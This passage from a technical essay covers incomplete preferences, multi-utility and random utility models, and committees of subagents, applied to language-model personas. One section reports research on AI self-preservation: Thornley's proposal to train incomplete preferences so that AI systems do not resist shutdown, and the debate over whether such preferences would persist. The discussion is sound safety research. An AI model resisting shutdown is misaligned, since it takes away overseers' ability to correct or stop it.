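A set that is not compact can avoid the difficulty. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) proves that, under the axioms of Dubra and colleagues, a representation always exists in which every function respects strict preferences. In the career example, we can keep A at 0 and A+ at 1, and use every value for B strictly between −2 and 2. Unanimity among these functions again gives a ≥ 2|b|, but the set is now infinite and no longer includes the two original personas.

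Evren uses a different rule, under which the agent strictly prefers x to y when every utility in a compact set gives x a strictly higher value, and is indifferent when every utility gives them equal values. Under this rule, the two personas yield a strict preference for the lottery over A only when p is greater than 2/3, and at 2/3 the agent has no preference. The corresponding continuity axiom requires strict preferences to persist under sufficiently small changes to either lottery. Another axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between y and any lottery that is both a limit of lotteries better than y and a limit of lotteries worse than y.

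The new rule has a drawback, which Evren acknowledges. If Persona 2 did not care about the lawyer's salary, the agent would have no preference between A and A+, even though Persona 1 wants the raise and nobody objects. Under the original rule, the agent would prefer A+.

In return, the agent's acceptable choices become easy to find. A lottery is acceptable if the agent strictly prefers no other available lottery to it. Evren proves that if a menu contains every mixture of its lotteries, the acceptable ones are exactly those that maximize some weighted average of the utilities in the set. This is called scalarization because it replaces several objectives with a single number. Suppose the menu contains A+, B and all lotteries between them. Persona 1 would choose A+ and Persona 2 would choose B, but a 50–50 lottery between them is also acceptable. If Persona 1 has weight 1/4 and Persona 2 has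 weight 3/4, A+ and B both have an average utility of 4.75, so every lottery between them maximizes the average.

The method can miss acceptable options if the menu does not include mixtures. Let C be a career that combines some legal work with some music, with utility 5 for Persona 1 and 4.4 for Persona 2. If the menu is just A+, B and C, the agent does not prefer A+ or B to C, since Persona 2 prefers C to A+ and Persona 1 prefers C to B. But no weighted average ranks C first. A 50–50 lottery between A+ and B would give the personas 5.5 and 4.5, which is better than C for both, so at least one of A+ and B must beat C on any average. An agent that chooses C from this menu therefore cannot be maximizing an average of the personas' utilities, though it might be following their unanimous preferences.

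Evren treats each utility as a possible self, which fits only if every utility respects the agent's strict preferences. Under the rule of Dubra and colleagues, the agent is more like a coalition of distinct individuals who accept any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. An individual who is indifferent between its best options may pick one that the coalition would reject. For example, Persona 1 might keep A even though the agent strictly prefers the lottery with p = 2/3.

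The two rules disagree only when at least one persona is exactly indifferent and another is not. In the career example, that happens at isolated probabilities such as 2/3, which an experiment would be unlikely to test. The difference would be easier to detect if some personas were indifferent to a whole topic, such as money.

### When continuity is not enough

The finite proof requires continuity only along the line between two lotteries, which is enough to close a convex cone when there are finitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues asked whether this would also be enough for their infinite version. McCarthy and colleagues show that it is not, because every space of lotteries with uncountable dimension (roughly, one where uncountably many independent changes are possible) has a preorder that satisfies independence and this form of continuity but has no expected multi-utility representation.

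Their counterexample adapts a construction by Victor Klee. It has uncountably many goods and a separate change d. For every n, the agent accepts d when it comes with 1/n² units of each of any n different goods, but the agent does not accept d alone.

For any linear utility function that respects these preferences, there is some number N such that infinitely many goods have utilities between −N and N, because the stock is uncountable. A bonus of n of these goods is worth at most n × N/n² = N/n, which becomes negligible as n grows. Since d plus the bonus always has a utility of at least zero, d alone must too. Every such utility function therefore ranks d at least as high as no change, so unanimity wrongly implies that the agent accepts d.

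The argument fails if there are only countably many goods. We can give the goods utilities of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so a bonus of n different goods is always worth at least 1. We can therefore give d a utility of −1, which respects the agent's preferences and reflects its refusal to accept d alone. McCarthy and colleagues prove that continuity along lines is always enough when the dimension is countable. It can also be enough in larger spaces if a countable collection of the agent's preferences is, in a precise sense, at least comparable in strength to all the others.

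Stronger continuity conditions help only partly. McCarthy and colleagues consider requiring that, for any given lottery, the lotteries at least as good form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. They use the weakest notion of closeness that makes every expected utility function continuous. Some preferences that meet this condition still have no representation. McCarthy and colleagues leave open whether it would be enough to also require that preferences hold in the limit when both lotteries vary at once.

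Leonetti studies lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from a larger set. When that set is countable, preferences have an expected multi-utility representation exactly when they form a preorder satisfying independence and continuity for convergent sequences. When it is uncountable, some preferences satisfy the same axioms but have no such representation. This is consistent with the result of Dubra and colleagues, whose continuity axiom is stronger because more sequences of lotteries converge under their definition.

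These failures do not arise for lotteries that an experimenter can write in a prompt as a finite list of outcomes and probabilities. There are only countably many such outcomes, so if preferences over all lotteries on them satisfy the axioms, a set of expected utilities represents those preferences. McCarthy and colleagues also prove that, in this countable case, the set can be chosen so that every function in it respects the agent's strict preferences.

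## Sets of beliefs, and what an agent does without unanimity

Agents often have to choose without knowing the relevant probabilities. Suppose a bet is worth +10 to an agent if it rains tomorrow and −8 otherwise, while refusing the bet is worth 0. If the probability of rain is p, the bet's expected value is

10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8.

The agent has seen conflicting forecasts and considers every p from 0.3 to 0.6 reasonable. Over that range, the bet's expected value runs from −2.6 to 2.8 and is positive only when p is above 4/9. The agent knows exactly how much it values winning and losing, but it has no preference between taking the bet and refusing it.

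### One utility and many probabilities

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed a theory for cases like this, which appeared in a journal in 2002. It takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. An act f assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as rain or no rain. The agent has one utility function u and a set P of probability distributions, and

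f ≽ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in P,

where E_p is the expected value under p. This is the unanimity rule for lotteries with the roles of probabilities and utilities reversed. If the agent's preferences are complete, P contains just one distribution and the standard theory returns, as *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) explains.

The agent with the rain bet passes the small-improvement test. If the prize rises from 10 to 11, the bet's expected value ranges from −2.3 to 3.4, depending on p. The new bet is better than the old one at every p, but the agent still has no preference between it and refusing. The agent would prefer to bet only if the prize rose to about 18.7, and would prefer to refuse only if it fell to about 5.3. So an agent can have incomparable options even when its tastes don't conflict. A language model's personas could all want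 the same things and still disagree about a choice because they expect different things to happen.

A set of beliefs can also reflect how much evidence the agent has. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, starts from a set of prior beliefs about the parameters of a linear regression. Updating these priors on the data gives a set of posterior means with the same properties as a standard confidence region.

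### Beliefs and tastes together

Personas may differ in both respects. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral persona, whose utility is the number of dollars it receives, thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. A cautious persona, whose utility is the square root of that number, thinks it is 0.6. The ticket is worth $30 to the first. Its expected utility for the second is 0.6 × √100 = 6, the same as for $36. The other two combinations of belief and taste give quite different values:

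| Sure amount as good as the ticket | Rain has probability 0.3 | Rain has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $30 | $60 |
| Cautious | $9 | $36 |

Karni and Vierø propose separate measures of incompleteness in beliefs and tastes. For beliefs, they compare the ticket with lotteries that pay $100 with a known probability. The two personas disagree when that probability is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the measure is 0.3. For tastes, they compare a lottery with sure amounts. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to the risk-neutral persona and $25 to the cautious one, so the measure is $25. For their overall measure, they compare the ticket itself with sure amounts. The personas disagree only about amounts between $30 and $36, because their differences in belief and taste nearly cancel. If each belief could be paired with each taste, the range would be $9 to $60.

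In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) thinks the model that allows every combination of beliefs and tastes has no compelling basis in axioms, but notes that it arises naturally when people assess beliefs and tastes separately. If an experimenter gave a language model one questionnaire about probabilities and another about risk, the answers would not show which belief went with which taste. The experimenter might then conclude that the language model could not compare the ticket with $20, although both personas prefer the ticket. A set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function, makes more sense for personas.

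Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give axioms for models in which beliefs and tastes both vary, and for the two special cases in which only one does. The disagreement is confined to beliefs if the agent can compare any two lotteries with known probabilities. The two personas together fail this condition because they disagree about whether $40 is better than a 50% chance of $100. The disagreement is confined to tastes if the agent has a single probability for rain, so that the ticket is exactly as good as a lottery with that probability and the same prizes. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, show that, given independence and continuity, one partial form of completeness holds exactly when the agent's preferences can be represented with a single belief or a single taste.

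It is harder to guarantee that each member of the set has one belief and one set of tastes. An agent can satisfy state-independence, Anscombe and Aumann's standard axiom, even if the individual utilities do not, as in the earlier example of personas whose taste for tea or coffee changes with the weather. When preferences are incomplete, the axiom may apply to few comparisons, and Nau proves that it then guarantees only one member of the representing set that pairs a single belief with a single set of tastes.

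Nau therefore strengthens the axiom. Suppose a preference between two lotteries still holds when we mix in an extra choice between tea and coffee that matters only if it rains. Roughly, the preference must also hold when the extra choice matters only if it is dry, with its weight adjusted for the range of probabilities the agent allows. In one example, every probability-utility pair that fits the agent's stated preferences gives a particular lottery an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the usual axioms guarantee only 0.5. Applying the stronger axiom once raises the guarantee to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly brings the guarantee as close to 0.564 as we like.

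Averaging pairs causes another difficulty, which Nau illustrates with an example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Let the worst prize have utility 0 and the best have utility 1. One persona gives rain a probability of 0.1 and a middling prize a utility of 0.1. Another has 0.3 and 0.4. If we average their expected utilities equally, rain gets a probability of 0.2, but the middling prize gets two utilities:

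- If it rains: (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.325
- If it is dry: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.231

Each persona values the prize the same in any weather, but in their average the prize's value depends on the weather. Adding the average to the set leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, as it did for lotteries, but the average no longer describes a character with one belief and one set of tastes.

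### When one favourable belief is enough

In 2011, Lehrer and Teper studied an agent that weakly prefers f to g if at least one of its beliefs favours f. In the rain example, a probability of 0.6 favours the bet and 0.3 favours refusing, so the agent is indifferent between betting and refusing. It is also indifferent between refusing and the bet with a prize of 11, although it strictly prefers that bet to the original. This rule guarantees complete preferences, which unanimity does not, but it loses the transitivity that unanimity provides.

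Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a model that includes both rules. The agent has several selves, each with its own set of beliefs. A self favours f if f is at least as good under every one of its beliefs, and the agent weakly prefers f if at least one self favours it. The model reduces to the unanimity rule when there is only one self, and to Lehrer and Teper's rule when every self has just one belief.

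The same preferences can also be represented the other way round, by selves who each need only one favourable belief but must all agree. The sets of beliefs generally differ between the two representations. So even if we knew that an agent's preferences had this general form, we could not tell whether it contained strict selves who can each act alone or lenient selves who need everyone's consent.

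Nakamura and Yanagita then restore some of the usual rationality conditions for such an agent. If its preferences are complete, it can be modelled as making both kinds of comparison and accepting f when either supports it. If its preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity, which stops an uncertain option from reversing the ranking of two options without uncertainty, it accepts f only when both comparisons support it. If both conditions hold, the agent averages the advantages that the two comparisons give to f.

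In these models, each belief is still either in a set or outside it, although some beliefs may seem only slightly plausible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers preferences that allow for degrees of plausibility. These preferences can violate transitivity and independence, and any that satisfy either condition reduce to the original unanimity model. This reduction poses a difficulty for the persona-mixture view, in which context gives personas different weights, because simple unanimity ignores those weights.

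### Acting without a preference

A representation describes an agent's preferences but does not determine what the agent does when it has no preference between the options. In Nau's account, an agent should choose a preferred option if there is one, but choosing an option does not show that the agent prefers it.

Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which an agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. The agent therefore declines the rain bet if it doesn't already have it, and keeps the bet if it does. Similarly, if a ticket pays $1 when it rains, a risk-neutral agent with probabilities of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 buys it only below 30 cents and sells it only above 60 cents. Karni and Vierø show in a simple investment problem that greater incompleteness makes an investor respond less to price changes and makes the investor's position harder to predict.

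Inertia does not apply to an ordinary forced choice, such as asking a language model to choose between A and B, because neither option is the status quo. The experimenter could make A the status quo by giving it to the model and offering to swap it for B, but that is a different question.

A more permissive rule lets the agent choose any undominated option, meaning any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available one. In the career example, the agent may choose A or B when those are the only options, but when A+ is also available it may choose only A+ or B. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistent choice. The agent is willing to choose A when B is available, so the axiom requires it to accept A whenever A is available and it would accept B. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) recounts, Eliaz and Ok replaced this axiom in 2006 with a weaker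 one that allows for incomplete preferences.

The permissive rule can also leave an agent worse off over time. Suppose the agent has A+ and can swap it for B, then swap B for A. Each swap is between incomparable options, so the rule permits both. But the agent ends up with A when it could have kept A+. An agent with inertia would refuse the first swap.

### Committees with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) combines inertia with a multi-utility representation. In its example, an agent prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to one with either alone. An agent that has one topping will not swap it for the other. We can model the agent as a committee of two subagents, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, each with a veto over any change. Whichever topping the pizza has, the subagent who wants it vetoes the swap. The committee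 never pays for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with, because no series of unanimously approved changes can make any member worse off.

Each function in a finite multi-utility representation can be a subagent, so the argument covers any consistent preferences over finitely many options. But the result depends on each subagent having a veto. One reader imagined that each subagent could instead sabotage the pizza if it did not get its topping. If the pizza starts with pepperoni, the mushroom lover removes it and leaves plain cheese. With a veto, the pepperoni lover would have blocked this change, even though the subagents and their tastes are the same. Wentworth agreed that the outcome depends mostly on how the subagents interact. Knowing which personas a language model contains would therefore not be enough to predict its choices.

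Another reader asked which topping the agent would choose if it had neither. Wentworth replied that the preferences do not determine the choice, which depends on the system's internal structure. The same is true of a language model forced to choose.

The committee model can also explain choices that depend on past events. Wentworth describes someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. New York looks the same from outside in both cases, but the hidden state differs. In a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among traders. In a language model, it could be the weights of the personas, which earlier text could change. A preference reversal between two conversations could then come from a change in these weights rather than from random error or a cycle in one set of preferences.

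### Could the committee make a deal?

Inertia protects an agent from bad swaps, but it can also block good ones. Suppose the agent in the career example has A and knows it will be able to swap A for B, and then B for A+. Persona 1 vetoes the first swap because its utility would fall from 6 to 4. If the first swap went through, Persona 2 would veto the second because its utility would fall from 5 to 4. The agent therefore keeps A, although both personas prefer A+.

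In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that subagents in this position would make a contract. Here, each persona could give up one veto, raising Persona 1's utility from 6 to 7 and Persona 2's from 3 to 4. If the second swap becomes available only with probability q, the contract trades A for the earlier lottery between A+ and B, so both personas gain only when q is above 2/3. At lower probabilities, Persona 1 would need something in return, such as a concession in another choice.

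Wentworth and Lorell expect a committee with enough opportunities for such deals to fill in its missing preferences and behave like an agent with complete ones. Evren's scalarization result helps explain why. If the committee can choose any plan for its future decisions, including random mixtures of plans, every plan acceptable under Evren's rule maximizes some weighted average of the members' expected utilities. A committee that commits to such a plan at the start acts as if that average were its only utility function.

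The dispute matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have certain incomplete preferences so that they do not resist being shut down. If such systems would benefit from completing their preferences, the incompleteness might not last. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies, and offers several theorems in reply.

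Thornley replies that the agent can follow a different choice rule, such as refusing any option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, it would refuse to swap B for A. When the choices arise separately, it could still choose either of A and B, and either of A+ and B, while always choosing A+ over A, a pattern that no single utility function describes.

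This rule does not help the agent that misses the chance to get A+, since it has not turned down anything better than A. That agent has to look ahead and reject any plan when it strictly prefers the outcome of another available plan. If it knows that both swaps are coming, it rejects keeping A but may still end up with either B or A+. The rule Petersen uses works similarly and builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences contain no loop of weak preferences that includes a strict one.

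An agent can avoid the loss in this example by looking ahead, without completing its preferences. It may choose a plan that maximizes one weighted average in one situation, and a plan that maximizes a different average in the next. But if it treats its whole future as a single decision, it chooses one plan at the start and has no later choice in which to maximize a different average. Its behaviour may then be hard to tell apart from that of an agent with complete preferences. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the agent faces many separate decisions or plans for all of them together.

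The argument from contracts is weaker for personas that never act in the same run of a language model. If Persona 1 makes every choice in one conversation and Persona 2 makes every choice in another, neither can give up a veto in exchange for a later concession. A reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested that subagents could rely on reputation, or on a decision theory that lets them cooperate without communicating, but this would work only if the personas reasoned that way. Training might produce a similar result without bargaining if it rewarded the model's combined performance across many conversations. Personas that never share a run also cannot veto each other's choices, so the committee is a poor model of how they would act.

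## Unanimity, averaging and random draws

If only one persona acts in each run of a language model, the model may behave less like a committee than like an agent that draws its tastes at random. The same utilities could also belong to an agent that averages them. Suppose Persona 1 has a weight of 0.6 and Persona 2 a weight of 0.4:

| Choice | Unanimity | Averaging | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
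| A or B | No preference | A | A in 60% of trials |
| A+ or B | No preference | A+ | A+ in 60% of trials |
| A or A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ in every trial |

The weighted averages are 4.8 for A, 5.8 for A+ and 4.4 for B, so the averaging agent has a complete ranking.

For sure outcomes, unanimity depends only on how each persona ranks the options. Random draws also depend on the personas' weights. Averaging requires both the weights and a common utility scale. If we multiply Persona 2's utilities by 10, its preferences stay the same, but the averages become 15.6 for A, 20.2 for A+ and 22.4 for B, so B is now the best option.

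A persona mixture draws a persona at random, so it averages the personas' choice probabilities rather than their utilities. If a model instead averaged the utilities and applied the softmax at temperature 1, it would still choose A over B 60% of the time, but it would choose A+ over B 80% of the time and A+ over A only 73% of the time.

The outcome also depends on how long a draw lasts. In the earlier pair of swaps, the agent can swap A+ for B and then B for A. If one persona makes both decisions, the agent never ends up with A, because Persona 1 keeps A+, while Persona 2 swaps it for B and then keeps B. If the agent draws a new persona for each decision, it ends up with A 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6).

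### Random utility models

A random utility model consists of a set U of utility functions and a probability μ(u) for each. If there are no ties, the probability of choosing x from a menu S is the total probability of the functions that rank x highest:

P(x, S) = Σ μ(u), summed over every u in U that x maximizes in S.

When the menu contains only A and B, the agent in the career example chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. When A+ is added, the agent chooses A+ 60% of the time, B 40% of the time, and never A. Adding an option to a menu can lower the probability of choosing each of the others but never raise it.

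Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, developed the version for lotteries, where the agent draws a utility function and chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. They proved that choice probabilities fit such a model exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Monotonicity: adding a lottery to the menu never makes another lottery more likely to be chosen.
- Linearity: mixing every lottery in the menu with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is the independence axiom for random choice.
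- Extremeness: the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others in the menu.
- Mixture continuity: the probabilities change continuously as the proportions in a mixture of menus change.

Evren's unanimity rule can violate extremeness, which random draws satisfy. Under the unanimity rule, a 50–50 lottery between A+ and B is acceptable even when both careers are available. Under random draws, the agent would never choose that lottery, because each of the two personas strictly prefers one career and so ranks the lottery below it. An agent that often chooses the lottery in this case is therefore not drawing an expected utility function and maximizing it.

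With finitely many personas, some menus produce ties. If the lottery gives A+ with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, Persona 1 is indifferent between the lottery and A, so the model does not determine the choice in 60% of the trials. In the *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer let the agent draw another utility function to break the tie. The resulting choices still meet all four conditions, so they also fit a random utility model without ties. Roughly, this model spreads Persona 1's weight over utilities extremely close to its original one.

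### Recovering the personas from their choices

In the career example, the choice frequencies determine the rankings and their weights. The agent always chooses A+ over A, so the personas can differ only in whether they rank B above both, below both or between them. If a persona with any weight ranked B between them, the agent would choose A+ over B more often than it chooses A over B. It makes each choice 60% of the time, so no such persona has any weight. Unanimous preferences alone could not rule out such a persona.

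Four options are enough to break this uniqueness, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998. Consider two agents, each of which draws one of two rankings with equal probability:

| | Half the time | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | law, music, nursing, teaching | music, law, teaching, nursing |
| Agent 2 | law, music, teaching, nursing | music, law, nursing, teaching |

If a menu includes both law and music, each agent chooses them equally often. If it includes only one of them, both agents always choose it. If it includes neither, each agent chooses nursing and teaching equally often. The two agents therefore have the same choice probabilities for every menu, although they have no ranking in common.

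One could tell Agents 1 and 2 apart by asking two questions of the same draw. A preference for law over music goes with a preference for nursing over teaching in Agent 1, but with a preference for teaching over nursing in Agent 2. For a language model, this would mean asking both questions in one conversation, provided the persona does not change between them.

*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) proves that choice probabilities determine which rankings are in use only when they also determine all the weights. *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Turansick, 2025) shows that as the number of options grows, the share of possible rankings that an identifiable model can include tends to zero. So without some restriction on what personas may prefer, we generally cannot infer from choice frequencies which personas a model contains.

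Expected utility is such a restriction. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that choices between lotteries determine the distribution of expected utility preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof that needs only pairs of lotteries. We can apply this result to the careers with the rescaled utilities from earlier. Both personas assign 0 to A and 1 to A+, but Persona 1 assigns −2 to B and Persona 2 assigns 2.

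If an agent holds a lottery that gives every career some chance, we can offer it a small change that raises the probability of B by ε and lowers the probability of A+ by tε, with the probability of A making up the difference. (If t is negative, the probability of A+ rises.) A persona that values B at b gains ε(b − t), so it refuses the change when b is less than t. The frequency of refusals therefore equals the total weight of the personas with b below t. As t increases, refusals jump from zero to 60% at −2 and from 60% to 100% at 2. These jumps reveal both personas' values for B and their weights.

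Adding a third persona that valued B at 0 would add a jump at t = 0 but leave the unanimous preferences unchanged. For more outcomes, Lin repeats the procedure with different combinations of changes. A theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold implies that the distributions of all weighted sums of the utilities determine the utilities' joint distribution.

Even perfect data of this kind would not determine the common scale that averaging requires. We set the value of the raise from A to A+ at 1 for each persona, but their choices would be the same if the raise mattered ten times as much to Persona 2.

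Uniqueness can also fail if personas violate expected utility, as people do in the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that conflicts with the independence axiom. Lin shows that uniqueness survives under Gul's model of disappointment aversion, which adds one parameter for how heavily an agent weighs outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value relative to better ones. In weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not always with four or more. Lin calls the boundary "surprisingly subtle", since both models are close to expected utility.

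### From random draws to unanimity

Random draws and unanimity are closely connected. Suppose an agent draws from finitely many utility functions, each with positive probability, and makes no other errors. Let x R y mean that no draw ever ranks x below y. Since every function has some chance of being drawn, this is the same as

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

So R is exactly the unanimity preorder, and U is a multi-utility representation of it.

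If there are no ties, we can read R directly from choices between pairs, because x R y holds exactly when the agent chooses x over y every time. With ties, an agent might sometimes choose y even though no draw ranks y above x. Lin avoids this difficulty by assuming that we observe all the best options in each trial rather than a single choice.

The weights affect how often the agent makes each choice, but not the unanimity relation R. If Persona 2 had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.4, the agent would choose A over B 99% of the time, but A and B would still be incomparable under R. There would also be a 37% chance that Persona 2 never appears in 100 independent trials, and an observer would then wrongly conclude that all the personas prefer A.

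With softmax noise, any option can win on some trial, so R no longer ranks any option above another. We can instead say that x beats y if the agent chooses x over y with probability at least 1 − e, for some small e.

This relation need not be transitive. Suppose the agent draws a strict ranking for each choice, and that x beats y and y beats z. A draw ranks x below y with probability at most e, and y below z with probability at most e, so at least one of these happens with probability at most 2e. In all other draws, x is above y and y is above z, so x is above z. The agent therefore chooses x over z with probability at least 1 − 2e, but this probability may fall short of the threshold.

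The bound cannot be improved. Let e be 0.05, and suppose the agent draws these rankings:

- x, y, z in 90% of trials
- y, z, x in 5%
- z, x, y in 5%

The model chooses x over y 95% of the time and y over z 95% of the time, but x over z only 90% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, these preferences are not transitive, so they have no multi-utility representation. Each comparison in a chain lowers the guaranteed minimum by five percentage points, so after ten comparisons the model is only guaranteed to choose the first option over the last at least 50% of the time.

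If choices instead come from one noisy utility, following a softmax over fixed scores, the odds multiply. Odds of 19 to 1 for x over y and for y over z give odds of 361 to 1 for x over z, or a probability of 99.7%. The threshold relation is then transitive but still incomplete. At temperature 1, x beats y at the 95% threshold only if its score is at least 2.94 higher, and options with closer scores count as incomparable. Setting a threshold can therefore make preferences look incomplete even when there is only one utility.

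A threshold works best when errors are much rarer than the rarest persona. Suppose an error reverses each persona's answer 5% of the time. When both personas agree, the agent gives their answer 95% of the time. When they disagree about A and B, it chooses A with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. Any threshold above 59% and up to 95% recovers the unanimity preorder exactly. But if Persona 2 had a weight of only 0.02, the agent would choose A 93.2% of the time, and distinguishing this from agreement would take many trials.

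### Random choice as a sign of indecision

Economists have asked when random choices could come from incomplete preferences. Under Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition, choices can arise from a lack of strict preference if there is a preorder such that, in every menu, the agent sometimes chooses each undominated option and never a dominated one. The career example fits this definition if we use the unanimity preorder. The agent sometimes chooses A when the only alternative is B, but never when A+ is available.

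Not every persona mixture meets Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition. The career C, which combines law and music, has utility 5 for Persona 1 and 4.4 for Persona 2. The agent chooses C over A+ in 40% of trials and over B in 60%, so neither dominates C. Yet when all three are available, Persona 1 chooses A+ and Persona 2 chooses B, so the agent never chooses C. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that a random utility model meets their definition only if this never happens, meaning that whenever every utility function ranks something above an option, there is a single alternative that they all rank above it.

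A single utility with bounded errors meets this condition if each option's error can take the same values and every combination of errors is possible. If C sometimes beats each alternative in pairwise choices, it will also beat them all together when its error is most favourable and theirs are least favourable. So choices that fit incomplete preferences in this sense are not evidence of several personas.

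The earlier example of coarse perception shows how similar the two cases can look. Let A, B and A+ have utilities of 4, 4.6 and 5.2, and add an independent error of +0.5 or −0.5 to each, with equal probability. The agent always chooses A+ over A, but its choice between B and either of them varies. The persona mixture produces the same pattern of incomparability, but with different frequencies. Here the raise increases the legal career's chance of beating B from 25% to 75%, whereas in the mixture that chance stays at 60%.

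Ok and Tserenjigmid also consider experimentation, in which an agent has a complete ranking but occasionally tries inferior options. The options it chooses most often from a menu must be among the best there, and it must never choose a worse option more often than a better one. The career mixture also fits this description, with A+ ranked first and A and B tied for second. The agent chooses A over B 60% of the time when only those two are available, but A cannot rank above B, because when all three are available the agent chooses B 40% of the time and never chooses A. The same choices are therefore consistent with both complete and incomplete preferences.

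These definitions do not predict how often an agent will choose each option. *Incomplete risk attitudes and random choice behavior* (Karni, 2021) adds a probability distribution over the utilities in an expected multi-utility representation. When the agent cannot compare two lotteries, it behaves as if it draws a utility from this distribution and chooses the lottery with the higher expected utility.

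Karni suggests a psychological mechanism for this. An undecided person waits for another option, a "mental decoy", to come to mind. If the decoy is worse than one of the two options and incomparable with the other, the person chooses the one that is better than the decoy. Someone torn between A+ and B might think of A, notice that A+ is clearly better, and choose A+. If a worse job as a clarinettist came to mind instead, the person would choose B. *Irresolute choice behavior* (Karni, 2024) also applies the model to choices under certainty and uncertainty.

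Karni's 2021 paper also proposes an experiment. Suppose a lottery pays $80 or $120 with equal probability. It is worth $100 to a risk-neutral persona and about $99 to one whose utility is the square root of money, so only the first prefers it to a sure $99.50. Participants would state how likely they are to choose the lottery, wait 15 or 30 minutes, and then decide. Their payoffs would depend on the forecast so that, when the stakes are small, risk-averse participants do best by reporting roughly their true probability. A forecast strictly between zero and one would indicate indecision, and repeated choices would show whether the forecast was accurate.

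In *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, Karni and Safra (2016) model a person whose choices depend on a randomly selected "state of mind", which they describe as a possible mood or persona. The person's beliefs and tastes can both vary between states, and the probability of choosing an option is the total probability of the states in which the person prefers it.

This person also knows that their state of mind may change, and takes this into account when choosing which options to keep open. If the utilities in the career example are comparable, having only A+ available is worth 5.8 on average. Having both A+ and B available is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2, because each persona can choose its favourite. The agent averages over its personas to choose a menu, then draws one persona at random to choose an option from that menu.

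To make utilities comparable across states, Karni and Safra assume that people can compare experiences in different moods. For example, someone might prefer hearing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood to hearing Mozart's Requiem while depressed. Since people generally can't choose their mood, they can express such preferences only in words. The common scale needed for averaging therefore depends on what people say about themselves as well as on their choices.

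### Averaging when personas are undecided

The best-known argument for averaging comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose every individual in a society has complete expected utility preferences, as does the society as a whole. If the society weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights. So if a language model had complete expected utility preferences and respected every unanimous preference of its personas, it would have to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. But the theorem does not require these weights to match how often each persona appears.

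Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow both the society and its members to have incomplete preferences, each represented by a set of utilities. Under a technical condition that finite sets satisfy, the society respects unanimous preferences exactly when each of its utilities is a weighted sum that uses one utility from each member. Unanimity, which keeps the two personas' utilities separate, and averaging, which combines them with a single pair of weights, both fit this description.

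In an intermediate case, an agent averages the personas' utilities but considers every weight for Persona 1 from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable. It prefers one option to another only if that option has the higher average at every one of these weights. It has no preference between A and B, because B has the higher average when Persona 1's weight is below 0.5 and A does when it is above. But it prefers A+ to B, because A+ has the higher average whenever Persona 1's weight is above 0.25. The agent's preferences are incomplete, but the raise from A to A+ is large enough to settle the choice. A raise worth less than 0.8 to each persona would leave it unsettled.

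The society can have complete preferences even if the personas are undecided. Suppose Persona 2 cannot decide whether the clarinet is worth 5 or 3.5. The society can use just one of these values, or remain undecided by using both. Danan and colleagues point out that the weights are then even harder to determine than in Harsanyi's theorem, because different combinations of weights and individual utilities can produce the same social utility. The weights allowed for a persona may also depend on which of its utilities the society uses. For example, the society might combine Persona 2's value of 5 only with a weight of 1/4, and its value of 3.5 only with a weight of 3/4.

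In an earlier version of the paper, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) give a simpler proof for cases where finitely many utilities are enough. They treat each extreme utility of an undecided individual as a separate, artificial individual with complete preferences, then apply Harsanyi's theorem. The possible averages are the same either way, so one cannot tell from them whether a model contains one undecided persona or two decided ones.

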